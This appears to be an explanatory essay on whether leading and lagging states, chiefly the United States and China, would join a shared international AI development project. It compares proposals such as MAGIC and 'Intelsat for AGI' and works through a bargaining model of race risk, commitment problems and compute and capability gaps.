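# Why Leading and Lagging States Would or Would Not Join a Shared International AI Project

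## What a shared AI project would be, and which states lead

A shared international AI project is an organisation in which several states jointly fund, govern and carry out the development of advanced artificial intelligence. None exists yet at the frontier, where private companies, most of them American, build the most capable systems. Proposals such as "CERN for AI", "multinational AGI consortium" and "Intelsat for AGI" would move some or all of that work into a body that answers to several governments. Any version has to win over both the leading state, which would give up part of its advantage, and the lagging states, which would contribute money, talent or chips to a project in which they may always be junior partners.

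Each state will join only if it expects membership to be worth at least as much as staying out. Economists call this condition the state's *participation constraint*, and what it expects to get by staying out its *outside option*. For example, Anna and Ben are neighbours who work in the same town. Anna drives to work in twenty minutes, while Ben's bus takes seventy. Picking Ben up would add ten minutes to Anna's drive, so she agrees only if his share of the petrol money makes up for the delay, even though sharing a car would use less petrol than they use now. Ben will accept worse terms because his alternative is the bus. If he buys a car, he will want better terms, although the car pool has not changed.

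### The technical terms

A trained AI model consists of numbers called *model weights*, which its developer adjusted during training. Whoever holds the weights can run or alter the model, so anyone designing a shared project has to decide who keeps them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These models are called *open-weight*, and the rest are closed. *Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

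*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed definition, which is a problem because a treaty may have to use the term. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, use the definition in the charter of the American developer OpenAI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and acknowledge that people dispute the threshold. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill uses a more demanding definition, AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the best human experts. A government could believe that AI meeting the first definition is close and AI meeting the second is far off, so the value it places on a seat in the project would depend on which definition applies. MacAskill's draft treaty would,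 if necessary, let a committee of experts decide when developers have reached AGI.

### Three things called "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Chatham House, its member states had to pool expertise and funding to build its accelerators, and they reached a scale of work that none could have managed alone. GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, traces the idea of a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who floated it at a summit in the city in 2017. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts in the literature and reports no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. It compares the five using Porter's five forces, a business-school method for judging how much value an organisation can keep in the face of rivals, suppliers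 and customers. Three broader types are enough for the question of who would join, because members hand over something different in each.

One type is a research centre. Members pay for a place where scientists have good equipment and the freedom to work as they choose, and the results are shared with everyone or nearly everyone. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a European plan for such a centre, focused on trustworthy AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outline a narrower version, an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on reducing risks. They doubt whether companies would grant enough access, and whether it is wise to draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that have the frontier models. A leading state could join such a centre without giving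 up much, since its companies keep what they have. For the same reason, membership gives lagging states little control over frontier AI.

Another option is a pooled computing facility, in which states buy chips together and share time on them, and each member's universities and firms build what they like. Europe already has some of the pieces. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, and five planned "Gigafactories" of more than 100,000 chips each. The paper also argues that pooling makes particular sense for training, because training a model costs the same however many countries use the result. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay its own share. The paper projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about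 $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the computing cluster behind it from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. Countries that cannot pay these sums have a much stronger reason to pool than countries whose companies already pay them.

The third type is a joint developer, a member-controlled organisation that trains frontier models itself. Miles Brundage uses "CERN for AI" in this sense in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, where he argues for merging existing frontier efforts into a single, highly secure project. A joint developer may compete with private companies, as in the plan by Abecassis and colleagues for countries other than the two AI superpowers. It may instead hold a monopoly, in which case its members forbid frontier development anywhere else.

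Much depends on whether the project has a monopoly. If it doesn't, a state that declines to join is roughly where it was before. If the members ban rival training runs and can enforce the ban, staying out becomes much less attractive, and a state may join on terms it would otherwise have refused. A monopoly would also require the leading state to stop or absorb the work of its own companies, which is a far larger concession than paying for a laboratory.

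The original CERN is a limited guide to how a shared AI project could attract a leading state. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a critic of the EU's plans recalls that twelve countries founded the laboratory by binding treaty because none of them could rebuild its physics alone or rival the United States and the Soviet Union. All the founders were behind, so they had good reason to pool their resources and did not need to persuade a leader to join. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was speaking from a similar position when she proposed to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN", in a passage quoted by the Centre for Future Generations. A project that includes the United States would have to persuade a leading state to join.

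### Building and inspecting

Some proposals call for an inspection agency instead of a joint developer. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material. Ho and colleagues describe an AI counterpart that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, but would not train models. A state that accepts inspection keeps its companies, its model weights and most of its lead, but gives up some secrecy and some freedom to neglect safety. Members of a joint developer share the technology itself, or at least control over it.

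Hausenloy and colleagues argue that inspecting a finished model is insufficient because a system's abilities may grow quickly during training, so inspectors may arrive too late. They propose monitoring development from inside a single institution instead. Their argument is weaker against inspectors who can halt a training run midway, and a monopoly would also need inspectors to assure members that nobody is training in secret. The two kinds of body can also support each other. Ho and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that a share in jointly developed AI could be the reward that brings states into an inspection regime.

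### MAGIC and "Intelsat for AGI"

MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, is one of the two clearest proposals for the monopoly version. It would permit only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI, which they describe as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Signatory states would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of compute, require cloud providers to block them, and verify one another's enforcement. In time they would also monitor the chip supply and cut off states that refuse to sign or that break the rules. The plan targets compute because chips are physical, easy to detect and necessary for every current method. Its weak point, which Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, is that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so the threshold would have to keep falling.

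The facility would stand on neutral ground. Its researchers would start with models no stronger than existing ones, look for designs that they can show to be safe, and stop if they find none. Any state could join, and all members would share in the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries. Only a few vetted people would see the most sensitive work. The United States and China might champion the scheme together. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside whether those two or any other states would agree to the moratorium, which is the hardest question for a plan that demands so much of the leader.

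MacAskill's proposal follows the existing distribution of power more closely. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation, and presents it as unfinished work. It would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are included because they already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. The United States would hold a majority of the votes. Members would stop training frontier AI outside the project, which would contract one or more existing companies to build AGI.

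The proposal also sets terms for non-members. A non-member that stops training frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, a share of its equity, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A non-member that keeps training them would lose AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. He concedes that such a narrow founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on the leading state.

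### Who leads in compute

The United States is far ahead in AI compute by the standard figures. Abecassis and colleagues give it about 75% of the world total in late 2025, with 15% for China and 5% for the EU. They count 1,079,000 H100-equivalent chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 members combined. The percentages rest on data from May 2025, when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, surveyed a sample of large chip clusters. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times the number in those three groups, and a few months of growth cannot explain the difference.

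A newer estimate, in the October 2026 entry of Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and data on domestic production. It puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch's cluster data, treats Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing is hidden. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total of about two million, or some 12% of Stanford's world figure, which is close to the 10% from customs and production data.

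China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

### Who leads in capability

The lead is much shorter when measured by what the models can do. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. An American agency may have reasons to find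 American models ahead, but both results fall well inside Epoch's range.

Other measurements from 2026 show a narrower gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on its tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 for open-weight models from any country.

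Stanford's annual AI Index goes further and declares the gap between the two countries "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, and that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. Epoch instead shows an unbroken American lead, a conflict that only the choice of measure can explain. The 2.7% gap is easier to reconcile with Epoch's results, because a few per cent in score can represent several months of work. On Epoch's scale, where leading models score around 150, a four-month lag was worth about eight points, or some 5%.

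Relative positions also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best American model on that index scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggests that a lag of three to six months could grow to nine. Part of the drop comes from a change in how the index is calculated. The nine-month forecast also depends on Washington keeping Chinese firms from renting advanced chips abroad, and on American companies stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. A fair estimate for late 2026 is that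 China lags by about half a year and that the gap is probably widening.

Most other states have no comparable figure in months, because they have no near-frontier model to measure. They can buy American models or download Chinese ones that are only a few months behind. But they are much further behind in building their own, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign supplier can restrict or withdraw what it sells. China and Canada are both lagging states, but only China could stay out of a shared project and keep building near-frontier models of its own.

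## How the room for a deal changes with the capability gap

Whether two states can agree on a shared project depends on what each would get from racing instead, which depends on how far apart their AI capabilities are. A small model with a leader and a laggard shows the connection. All its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

### A bargaining model with two states

Developing advanced AI first, and keeping control of it, is worth 100 to either state. A race ends in catastrophe with probability p, in which case neither state gets anything. If there is no catastrophe, the leader wins with probability q, and the state that loses gets nothing. The leader can therefore expect 100(1 − p)q from a race, and the laggard can expect 100(1 − p)(1 − q).

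The two states can also build the technology together. A joint project has no rival to beat, so it can be more cautious. Suppose its chance of catastrophe is 5% and that delay and administration reduce its value by another 5. It is then worth J = 100(1 − 0.05) − 5 = 90. The leader receives a share s of that value, which includes profits, access and influence, and the laggard receives the rest. The leader joins if sJ ≥ 100(1 − p)q, and the laggard joins if (1 − s)J ≥ 100(1 − p)(1 − q). The *zone of agreement* is the set of values of s that satisfy both conditions.

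| Illustration | q | p | Leader expects from a race | Laggard expects from a race | Leader's share s that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.55 | 0.30 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 0.43 to 0.65 |
| Medium gap | 0.80 | 0.15 | 68 | 17 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Large gap | 0.95 | 0.08 | 87.4 | 4.6 | none |

The leader's chance of winning, q, shifts the zone without changing its width, which depends on the risk of catastrophe, p. The two states' race values always add up to 100(1 − p), and q only determines how that sum is split. The gain from cooperating is the project's value, 90, minus that sum, so the zone's width as a share of the project's value is 1 − 100(1 − p)/90. When p is 0.10, the zone shrinks to a single point, and at any lower p there is no deal. In the large-gap case, the two states together expect 92 from a race and only 90 from the project. The leader would accept a deal that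 gave the laggard just 2, but the laggard expects 4.6 from racing.

One doubtful assumption in this set-up is that states can divide the prize. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reject it for technologies of this kind in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, because the reward may be so large that power shifts abruptly to whoever gets there first. The objection is strongest for military supremacy, since it is hard to see what owning 35% of it would mean. Revenue, access to models and votes are easier to split, so a lagging state could take its compensation in those.

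The other is that nobody outside the project is racing. Suppose the United States pooled its work with Canada and Japan while China carried on alone. The project would face much the same catastrophe risk as the leader would by itself, and would still cost 5 to run. With p at 0.15, the project would be worth 80, less than the 85 its members expect without it. A project of allies therefore needs some other source of gain, such as money or inputs that the leader lacks.

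### Promises that the leader could later break

The agreement gives the laggard a share, but it has to hold after the project succeeds, when the laggard is much weaker. The laggard can threaten to walk out and race only until then. Once the project succeeds, the race is over, and a leader that holds the model weights and most of the chips can stop sharing and lose little. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that is good for all sides fails because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so.

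Suppose that, whatever the treaty promises, the laggard can count on only 10 after success. In the medium-gap case it expects 17 from a race, so it refuses to join, even though the project is worth 5 more to the two states combined than the race is. A larger promise would not help, because the laggard would not believe it. Exit rights or joint custody of the weights might raise the guaranteed 10. Paying the laggard in advance would not ensure its cooperation, because it could take the money and keep racing.

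*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines which kinds of compensation last. In its model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge over many periods, and one discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, though nobody knows which. Each state that does research may cause accidents that harm both. The leader can keep the laggard out of the race by making regular payments or sharing its older discoveries.

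Deals in which the leader pays the laggard to stop its research often fail. A laggard that stops falls steadily further behind, so its threat to start again weakens, and at some point the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and would resume the race before that point. The leader expects that in turn, so it never starts paying. Sharing technology avoids this problem by holding the gap constant, so the laggard's threat does not weaken. For some parameter values, however, only payments work. Payment deals are also more likely to last when discoveries come slowly.

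In one case of Stafford and Trager's model, the two states cooperate only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. This at first seems to contradict the bargaining model, in which the range of deals both states would accept is widest when the race is closest.

The difference comes from what the laggard receives. In the technology-sharing deal, the leader always reaches transformative AI first and keeps it, which caps the laggard's compensation. Capping that compensation at 20 in the bargaining model produces the same pattern. The small-gap deal fails because the laggard needs 31.5, which is above the cap. The medium-gap deal works because the laggard needs only 17 and the leader is willing to give up as much as 22. The large-gap deal fails as before, because the leader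 insists on 87.4 of the 90. A close race therefore favours a deal only if the leader can credibly offer the laggard close to half.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated only a ban on spreading the weapons. They added articles on sharing civilian nuclear technology after other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. Those states were close enough to a bomb to be worth compensating, but far enough behind to accept civilian technology in return. Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, disputes this reading, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to helping the states that signed when it ratified the treaty.

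### Expected shifts in power

The general theory of the commitment problem comes from research on war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Part of his answer was that a state may be unable to guarantee that it will keep an agreement. Robert Powell later traced many such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that expects to become weaker would accept a fair settlement if it lasted, but it knows that its rival will soon be strong enough to demand new terms. It may therefore prefer to fight before its rival gains that strength.

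In the bargaining model, suppose that the gap is small today but both states expect it to be large in two years. Racing now is worth 31.5 to the laggard, which the project could easily match. In two years, racing will be worth only 4.6, and a leader free to renegotiate will offer little more than that. Unless the leader can commit today to keeping the original terms, the laggard does better to race at once, even though both states would prefer a deal that held. The expectation of a growing gap is realistic, since Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's chip production gives Beijing a reason to fear it. A state may also attack early to stop a rival's technology from shifting the balance of power, a point for which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Fearon.

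Joining the project can shift power from the leader to the laggard. Suppose taking part raises the laggard's chance of winning a later race from 20% to 45%. If the laggard then leaves and the race is as dangerous as in the small-gap case, racing is worth 38.5 to the leader, compared with 68 if it had stayed out. A leader that cannot trust the laggard to stay will either refuse to join or refuse to share what it knows.

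### Leverage can reopen the zone

Laggards that would probably lose a race can still bargain if they supply an input the leader needs, such as chipmaking equipment, because they can threaten to withhold it. If withholding it would cut the leader's value of going alone from 87.4 to 75, the leader in the large-gap case would accept any share of at least 75/90, or 0.83. The laggards would still expect only 4.6 from a race, so they would accept a leader's share of up to 0.95. The threat therefore creates a zone from 0.83 to 0.95 where there was none, and this zone is wider than the one in the medium-gap case.

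It also eases the commitment problem. If the laggards can count on only 10 after success, both sides would sign, because the leader keeps 80, which is more than 75, and the laggards get more than 4.6.

Leverage helps only if using it would destroy value. If withholding the inputs improved the laggards' own chances enough to pass the leader's entire loss of 12.4 to them, they would expect 17 from a race, the two race values would again add up to 92, and the zone would close. It stays open only while the laggards expect less than 15 from a race. The threat also has to be believable, and suppliers would lose sales by carrying it out. The leader may also find other suppliers or build its own factories, and leverage that disappears before the project succeeds can't protect the laggards' share afterwards.

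### Whether a wider gap makes a race safer

The model's result that a large lead leaves nothing to bargain over depends on the assumption that a race becomes safer as the gap widens. If p stayed at 0.30 with a large gap, the bargaining zone would run from 0.74 to 0.96, as wide as it is with a small gap.

The standard argument for the assumption is that a leader with a comfortable margin does not need to sacrifice safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The probability that the AI works equals that team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is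 worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety x. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below x − Δ, so winning would be worth about x − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth x(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore holds back as long as x − Δ is no greater than x(1 − e), so the leader can set x no higher than Δ/e without being overtaken. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.70 gives a 30% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.92 gives 8%, the same risks as in the small-gap and large-gap illustrations. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

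Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually mean more risk, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge. A shared project would combine teams and might also reduce enmity.

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a better score only improves a state's chances. They call a race more *decisive* when a small advantage improves those chances by more. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the path was clearer and the United States was spending heavily. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller had raised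 the concern that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If governments come to believe that more compute reliably produces better AI, they may see the AI race as decisive too.

A capability gap may also make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn over time and choose in each period whether to deploy a technology they do not yet fully understand. In the model, a laggard waits if it is far behind or does not much mind losing. It deploys early if it is hostile to the leader and capable enough to have a real chance, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Under these conditions, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version of the technology it understands better.

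The result separates two kinds of lagging state. Stafford and colleagues think Britain is unlikely to trade safety for speed to match a new American weapon, but that Russia might. China, about half a year behind the United States and on poor terms with it, looks more like their frustrated laggard than their hopeless one. If so, a moderate American lead over China would not necessarily lower p, and the room for a deal between the two may be wider than the medium-gap case suggests.

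*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing towards AI far beyond human ability. In this model, racing carries a 15% risk whatever the capability gap. Using that risk (p = 0.15) in the large-gap illustration gives a narrow zone, from 0.90 to 0.95.

The gap still affects who races. Near parity, states are most tempted to race, and both do so unless they fear a catastrophe enough. With a larger gap, in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on such systems. Its 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, which the paper treats as uncertain.

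Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe another disadvantage of restraint for the leader. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, the level of capability that safety research can handle rises at a steady rate. Both firms race when the danger of exceeding that level is low, but they can hold each other to a safe pace when the danger is high. In this cautious equilibrium, the leader pauses once it is too far above that level, while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. The leader therefore loses some or all of its lead. A leader that foresees this may prefer a contract that preserves part of its advantage.

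A large lead might also provoke sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh note two recent proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. In the bargaining model, a believable threat works like withheld inputs: if it lowers the leader's expected value from 87.4 to 75 without enriching the laggard, it opens the same zone. But it also brings a risk of war that withheld machinery does not, and adding that risk to the model would make the race worse for both states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a complement to cooperation, because it could buy time in which joint work on safety might succeed. But a leader that signed only under threat would have a strong incentive to strengthen its defences and renegotiate later.

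### How bad a catastrophe is, and how much a rival's gain hurts

In the bargaining model, a catastrophe and a loss are both worth zero. If a catastrophe is instead worth −100 to each state, the large-gap case does have a bargaining zone, from 0.94 to 0.98. The laggard's expected payoff from a race is then −3.4, so it would accept very little in a deal. Roussel and colleagues also find that both states pause when losing control would be bad enough relative to the prize.

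*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion, that racers may deploy as if the danger were absent, however large it is. For example, a state that expects its rival to deploy anyway has no reason to wait, because waiting would not spare it the disaster, whatever its size. A binding agreement changes this because it changes what the rival does. The pessimistic result therefore applies to states that cannot make a deal, and is less informative about whether they would want one.

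Rivalry is harder for a deal to accommodate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two competing economies that each value their own AI capability minus some fraction of the other's. In this model, an economy that slows down for safety falls behind, so both cut safety to the minimum. This result arises partly because the model leaves catastrophe out of what the two economies value.

The bargaining model can include the same kind of rivalry while still accounting for the catastrophe. If each state subtracts a fraction ψ of the other's payoff from its own, the width of the bargaining zone shrinks by a factor of (1 − ψ)/(1 + ψ). With ψ at one half, the small-gap zone narrows from 0.43–0.65 to about 0.50–0.58. At ψ = 1, each state counts the other's gain as an equal loss, and the zone's width falls to zero. A deal remains possible at lower values of ψ, but negotiators have much less room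 for error.

### Not knowing who is ahead

Negotiators who disagree about the gap can fail to reach a deal even when one would benefit both sides. Suppose that in the medium-gap case the leader puts its chance of winning a race at 80% and the laggard puts its own at 30%. The leader then demands at least 68 and the laggard at least 25.5, for a total of 93.5 from a project worth 90. Their estimates add up to 110%, and in this case anything above about 106% prevents a deal. In the small-gap case, where a race is more dangerous, a deal remains possible until the estimates add up to nearly 129%.

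Uncertainty doesn't make a deal harder if both states share it. If neither knows who would win but both put the leader's chance at 80%, the bargaining zone doesn't change. A deal is harder to reach when each state has private reasons for confidence, which is another part of Fearon's explanation of war. The states can't solve this simply by sharing what they know, because each gains by misleading the other. A laggard that seems close can ask for more than 31.5, while one that seems far behind may have to settle for 17. The leader therefore gains by exaggerating its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on arms races in which states keep their strength secret to bargain better, even when secrecy makes war more likely.

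Bluffing can also start a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he wanted to persuade the Americans that they were hopelessly behind. Instead the United States, whose air force already believed it was far behind, built missiles quickly. When it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

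Governments could easily make similar mistakes about AI. Washington can cite Epoch AI's finding of an unbroken American lead, while Beijing can cite Stanford's finding that the gap has effectively closed. Both findings concern models that outsiders can test, and a developer's internal systems may be further ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show in their model of pacing that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see such systems, because a firm can use the delay to build a bigger lead before the other responds.

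Armstrong and colleagues find that better information about capabilities often makes a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both capabilities. Teams that discover they are close together cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this harm outweighs the benefits of openness only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise openness lowers the risk, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

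These models leave out the main use of information in a shared project, which is to show each side whether the other is keeping its promises. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each want to stop before a disaster if the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, but if they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster comes.

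If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes self-enforcing again.

A technology-sharing deal probably doesn't require perfect monitoring. *The IAEA Solution* includes one version in which the laggard can do research in secret and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. In both, a deal still works for some parameter values, but it fails in some cases where it would have worked under full information. The laggard has the least reason to do secret research when transformative AI is a long way off, because years of that work would cost more than the chance of winning is worth. As transformative AI gets closer, the same deal needs better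 inspection.

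## What a leading state gives up and gains by pooling

The bargaining model represents the drawbacks of pooling as a single deduction of 5 for delay and administration. A real government would face several drawbacks, and most of them depend on who else is in the project and what would happen without it. The United States has a strong alternative to joining, since private companies already build frontier AI there at their investors' expense.

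### What the leader gives up

A leading state most obviously gives up part of its lead, because the other members of a joint developer learn some of what its companies know. This matters most when a member is a close rival. A project of allies would shorten the American lead over Canada or Japan, which the United States has little reason to fear, and it might lengthen the lead over China. MacAskill expects a longer lead over China because the members would combine their resources, and he wants the project to fund training runs three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The allies have few chips to add, so the larger runs would need new money and governments willing to speed up construction of power plants and data centres.

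A state gives up less by sharing control of a military technology if it can separate the civilian and military uses. Governments could do this with satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, notes that armed forces set up their own systems alongside Intelsat. AI is harder to divide, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in a foreign army's. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would decide most questions alone, but it would need the consent of five other founders to deploy a model or release its weights. The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. A president who expected to need the AI in a war would see these limits as a serious drawback. Leaving defence work to national programmes would reduce that drawback, but would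 also weaken the ban on training outside the project.

Slow decisions are damaging when a state's lead is short. With China about half a year behind, one six-month dispute could use up the American advantage. Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years of its founding, under temporary rules that favoured the United States, but talks on permanent rules began in 1969 and the resulting agreements did not take effect until 1973.

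More members also mean more people with access to secrets. MacAskill sees this as a disadvantage of an international project compared with a US-only government project. But he thinks an international project could be more secure than private companies, because governments would be more involved. The extra risk is therefore small if the companies' secrets are already easy to steal. It is also smaller among the five English-speaking founders, which already share intelligence.

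Sharing profits costs the leader little if its partners pay a fair price for their shares. If they pay only their share of the project's costs, the leader gives up more as the AI's value rises. Suppose a project costs $100 billion, and the partners pay half and own half. If the finished AI is worth $120 billion, the leader gives up $10 billion, half of the $20 billion surplus. If it is worth $1 trillion, the leader gives up $450 billion. The equity that MacAskill promises to countries that stop frontier training would take another 10%.

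### Money, talent and legitimacy

MacAskill divides the American reasons for joining into "carrots", the benefits of membership, and "sticks", the threats other states could make if the United States went ahead alone. His first carrot is cost-sharing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of five American companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI. The European Union's programme for large AI data centres combines up to €10 billion of public money with a hoped-for €20 billion from investors, together about 5% of the American figure. A shared project would also shift some of the cost from investors to taxpayers.

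Cost-sharing would matter more if investors lost confidence or if training became too expensive for them. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for 2028, so both can be right only if the cost rises about 150-fold in the following two years. A shortage of money has pushed Washington to share before. According to *Capturing Fortress Europe*, a study of the Joint Strike Fighter, the Pentagon developed the aircraft with other countries to secure sales in Western Europe after American weapons budgets fell sharply in the 1990s. In return, it could have to hand a great deal of work and technology to foreign industries. American AI companies have no comparable shortage of funds.

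Pooling might help the United States attract talent, because foreign researchers may hesitate to help build AGI that only the United States will control. MacAskill adds that the best American researchers might be reluctant to join a government project and accept its strict security rules unless it was international. But researchers already work for private companies, so this second benefit exists only if the alternative is a national government project. Other governments could also press the United States to pool by forbidding their citizens to work on American AI. This threat looks weak, because many of those researchers could stay in the United States and seek citizenship there. Recruiting foreigners also conflicts with secrecy. According to Brookings, a US directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models.

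Of the gains from pooling, legitimacy has the best historical support. When the United States shared satellite communications through Intelsat, it had the technology to act alone. COMSAT, the company it set up to run the system, had raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology was not good enough. Forethought's history attributes the American decision largely to competition with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of developing countries, which an imposed system would have damaged. Satellites also needed ground stations abroad, so the United States needed some foreign consent anyway. AI companies can serve most countries over the internet without a comparable agreement. Legitimacy is therefore worth most to a leader that is competing for other countries' support, and it can lose value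 quickly. The end of the Cold War weakened American support for Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

Pooling could also check domestic abuse of power, which is an unusual benefit because the government that signs the treaty is the one that loses power. MacAskill proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, so that no president could seize the finished system. A government that fears what its successors might do could value this, as could a legislature wary of the executive. A leader who wanted to use AI to stay in office would see it as a drawback. Citizens may gain more from keeping AI development spread across several regulated companies, since a single project creates some of the concentrated power that the checks must then contain.

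### Whether suppliers could carry out their threats

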